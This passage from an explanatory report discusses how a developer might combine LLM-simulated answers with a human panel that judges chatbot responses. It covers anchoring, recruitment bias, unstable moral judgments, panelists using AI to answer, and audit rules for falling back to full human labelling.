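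In the running example, the developer could split the 1,000 cases into 20 blocks of 50 and give each panelist a different block each wave. Every case would get five answers per wave, and after 20 waves every panelist would have judged every case. But if the waves were monthly, the last answers would arrive more than a year and a half after the first. A mismatch between the simulator and a panelist could then mean that the simulator was wrong or that the panelist had changed her mind. A shorter rotation, in which she repeats only a few blocks, would let the developer tell these apart sooner.

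### Showing people the simulated answer

In the fourth phase, the GESIS researchers would also show participants some of the model's answers and have them assess those instead of answering the questions themselves. They argue that this takes less effort, shows where the model is wrong, and gives people a say in how it represents them. At first, people would check every simulated answer.

A person who sees an answer before giving their own may move towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. The GESIS paper doesn't discuss this. Suppose the developer shows each panelist the simulator's prediction of his own verdict in case C, and 95 of the 100 predictions are "approve". If a quarter of the people who would have disagreed with their prediction accept it, approval rises from 60% to about 69%, which is enough to clear the two-thirds bar. The simulator's error then appears to shrink from 35 points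 to 26, even though the simulator hasn't improved.

Correcting a draft probably saves panelists a lot of work when the answer is long free text, but showing them a predicted yes/no verdict on a chatbot response saves little, because they have to read the response either way. The developer should therefore collect audit answers before panelists see the predictions. She can then show them the predictions and invite comments, which would keep most of what the GESIS researchers want. She could also measure anchoring by showing the prediction to a random half of the panelists before they answer and comparing the two halves.

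### Who would join

The GESIS researchers ran a first pilot in June 2026 on Prolific, an online platform where people do paid studies. They invited 6,032 German residents who were fluent in German, and 1,201 completed the survey. The researchers had capped the number of places, so these figures don't give a response rate. Participants earned €13.90 an hour, the German minimum wage.

| How likely would you be to join? | Ordinary panel | Hybrid panel |
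|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 42% | 26% |
| Somewhat likely | 41% | 43% |
| Total likely | 83% | 69% |

The drop came entirely from the most enthusiastic group. Participants also rated versions of the panel that differed in pay, in how sensitive the data were, and in whether the AI acted only on request or answered questions by itself. People were more willing to join a version with less sensitive data, an AI that acted only on request and 50% higher pay, and less willing to join the opposite version. Because all three conditions changed at once, this comparison doesn't show how much the extra money mattered.

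People who were likely to join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who weren't (3.63 against 3.13 on the researchers' scale). They were also more often men and somewhat further to the right politically, but no better or worse educated. The difference in attitude might not matter much for most survey topics, but for a panel that judges how chatbots should behave, it is close to the worst kind of nonresponse bias, because whether people join depends on the opinions the developer wants to measure.

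The pilot tested only recruitment and didn't simulate answers, choose questions by uncertainty or correct estimates. Its participants were volunteers from an online platform, who tend to be younger, more left-leaning and better educated than the public. The researchers say participants may not have understood that an AI model could take over some of their answers and so reduce their pay. They plan to keep recruiting people whose answers the models predict well, both to check the models and for other tasks.

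No live test of uncertainty routing on a real representative panel was publicly known by October 2026, though a polling company could have run one privately. The nearest work is Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, which describes simulated respondents built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel. Gallup is comparing the simulated answers with real ones and plans to measure how quickly the predictions become less accurate without updates. It isn't using the simulator's uncertainty to decide whom to ask, and it says it won't use simulated answers in its published population estimates.

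### How stable is a human answer?

A person may judge the same case differently the second time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and repeated the questions six to eight days later. People changed 49% of their ratings on a seven-point scale, and 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint.

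How consistently people answer a repeated question depends heavily on the case. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on a pair of patients, and 86 to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people, who changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average. Models fitted to the choices of the least stable people were less accurate, and the models' errors grew over time.

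The evidence closest to the running example is also the most limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a usual preference and goes against it at random, a 68% match means that they do so in 20% of their answers. A simulator that always predicted each person's usual preference would then be right about only 80% of their answers.

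The full panel's verdict is therefore less exact than the earlier calculations assumed. Suppose 70 of the 100 panelists usually approve of a response, and each panelist gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. On average, about 64 would approve, which is below the two-thirds threshold, and the number would typically vary by 3 or 4 points each time the panel was asked. Unstable answers pull the approval share towards 50%, so they matter most for cases near the threshold. Routing sends people many of the cases on which their answers are least repeatable.

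Some changed answers reflect further thought rather than noise, and those later answers are arguably better. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked participants for their reasons, and some then changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. But panelists who explain their verdicts month after month may stop resembling a public that has never thought about the matter.

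To tell noise from real change, the developer could repeat ten old cases each wave with the 25 panelists who judged them before. If 40 of the 250 answers change and about 20 go each way, she is mostly seeing noise, and averaging each person's old and new answers makes sense. If 35 of the 40 go from approval to disapproval, opinion has moved, and she should drop the old answers. This test can't distinguish steady drift from a reaction to being asked, so she would also need to compare long-standing members with new recruits.

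### Tired panelists and borrowed answers

A router that works well keeps sending panelists the hardest cases. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, people took about 9 to 10 seconds on average over the divisive pairs and under 8 over the others. Reading a chatbot's response to a terminally ill user takes far longer and may be upsetting. Tired people may answer carelessly or leave. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. They came from an online sample rather than a standing panel, and Keswani and colleagues don't report how many left because of the subject.

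The random audit helps here too. Under the developer's plan, each panelist's 50 cases would include about 12 confident ones, most of them easy. She should mix these in unmarked, since panelists who know that a case is "hard" may look for reasons to disagree with each other.

Some panelists may also have a chatbot answer for them. In the GESIS pilot, 6% said they usually used AI to write answers or pick options in their work on Prolific, while 73% reported no AI use. The rest mostly used it to polish their language. People have reason to under-report AI use, but the researchers found little sign of AI writing when they spot-checked the free-text answers.

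Chatbot answers are worse than random noise because they probably resemble the simulator's predictions, so the audit would undercount errors. In case C, if 6% of the answers came from a model that approves 95% of the time, approval would rise only from 60% to 62%. About 19% of the answers would have to come from the model to lift the response over the two-thirds bar. Gallup has looked for signs of automated answering in its own panel without adding trick questions, which can burden respondents and distort their answers. The simplest warning sign for the developer would be a panelist whose answers match the language models' much more closely than other people's do.

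### When to ask less and when to start again

The audit can also determine how many answers the developer buys in the next wave. In an ordinary case, as before, asking ten people is worth the cost if the label has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For simplicity, she can count each confirmed confident error as a wrong label. Her audit of 149 random cases includes about 119 confident ones, and the number of errors among them leads to one of three decisions:

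| Confident errors among 119 cases | What she does in the next wave |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer, two waves in a row | Asks less: drops the search for confident errors and saves about 1,280 answers |
| 7 to 11, or a first result of 6 or fewer | Keeps the full budget of 5,000 answers |
| 12 or more | Returns to full human labelling |

If the real error rate were 10%, she would find six or fewer errors only about 4% of the time, and hardly ever twice in a row. A simulator with a 2% error rate would pass each audit about 99% of the time. Twelve errors out of 119 is a 10% error rate, the point at which people's answers are worth their price on every confident case. Under full human labelling, she would not use any simulated label on its own. With 5,000 answers and ten per case, she could label 500 cases per wave and would have to leave the other 500 unlabelled until the simulator passed again.

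Even after two good waves, she should keep asking human panelists about the unsure cases and keep the audit at its full size. Together these take about 3,700 answers. The audit is her only general protection against drift. Grave cases go to the whole panel regardless of the audit results.

Some changes should stop her relying on old results before the next regular audit:

- She changes the model, or the provider does. The new one has to pass two audits before she asks less.
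- The simulator's average error moves by more than about 5 points between waves, which is roughly twice the standard error of the difference.
- A major event changes the subject, such as a widely reported case of a chatbot that wrongly accused an employee of fraud. She should send all cases of that kind to people until an audit covers them.

For averages, Krsteski and colleagues suggest another rule, which is to stop using simulated answers when the combined estimate is no more precise than the human answers alone. If simulated and real answers vary equally and the simulated ones are given full weight, they help only when their correlation with real answers is above 0.5, even if they are free. Few of the surveys described earlier came close to that correlation.

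Pew's twins would probably fail the audit. If their errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 12 points means about 18% of questions are off by more than 20 points. The twins may have been visibly unsure on some of those questions, and the developer's models may do better because they predict percentages. But if her simulator performed like Pew's, she would expect about 20 such errors among 119 cases, well over the 12 at which she would return to full human labelling.
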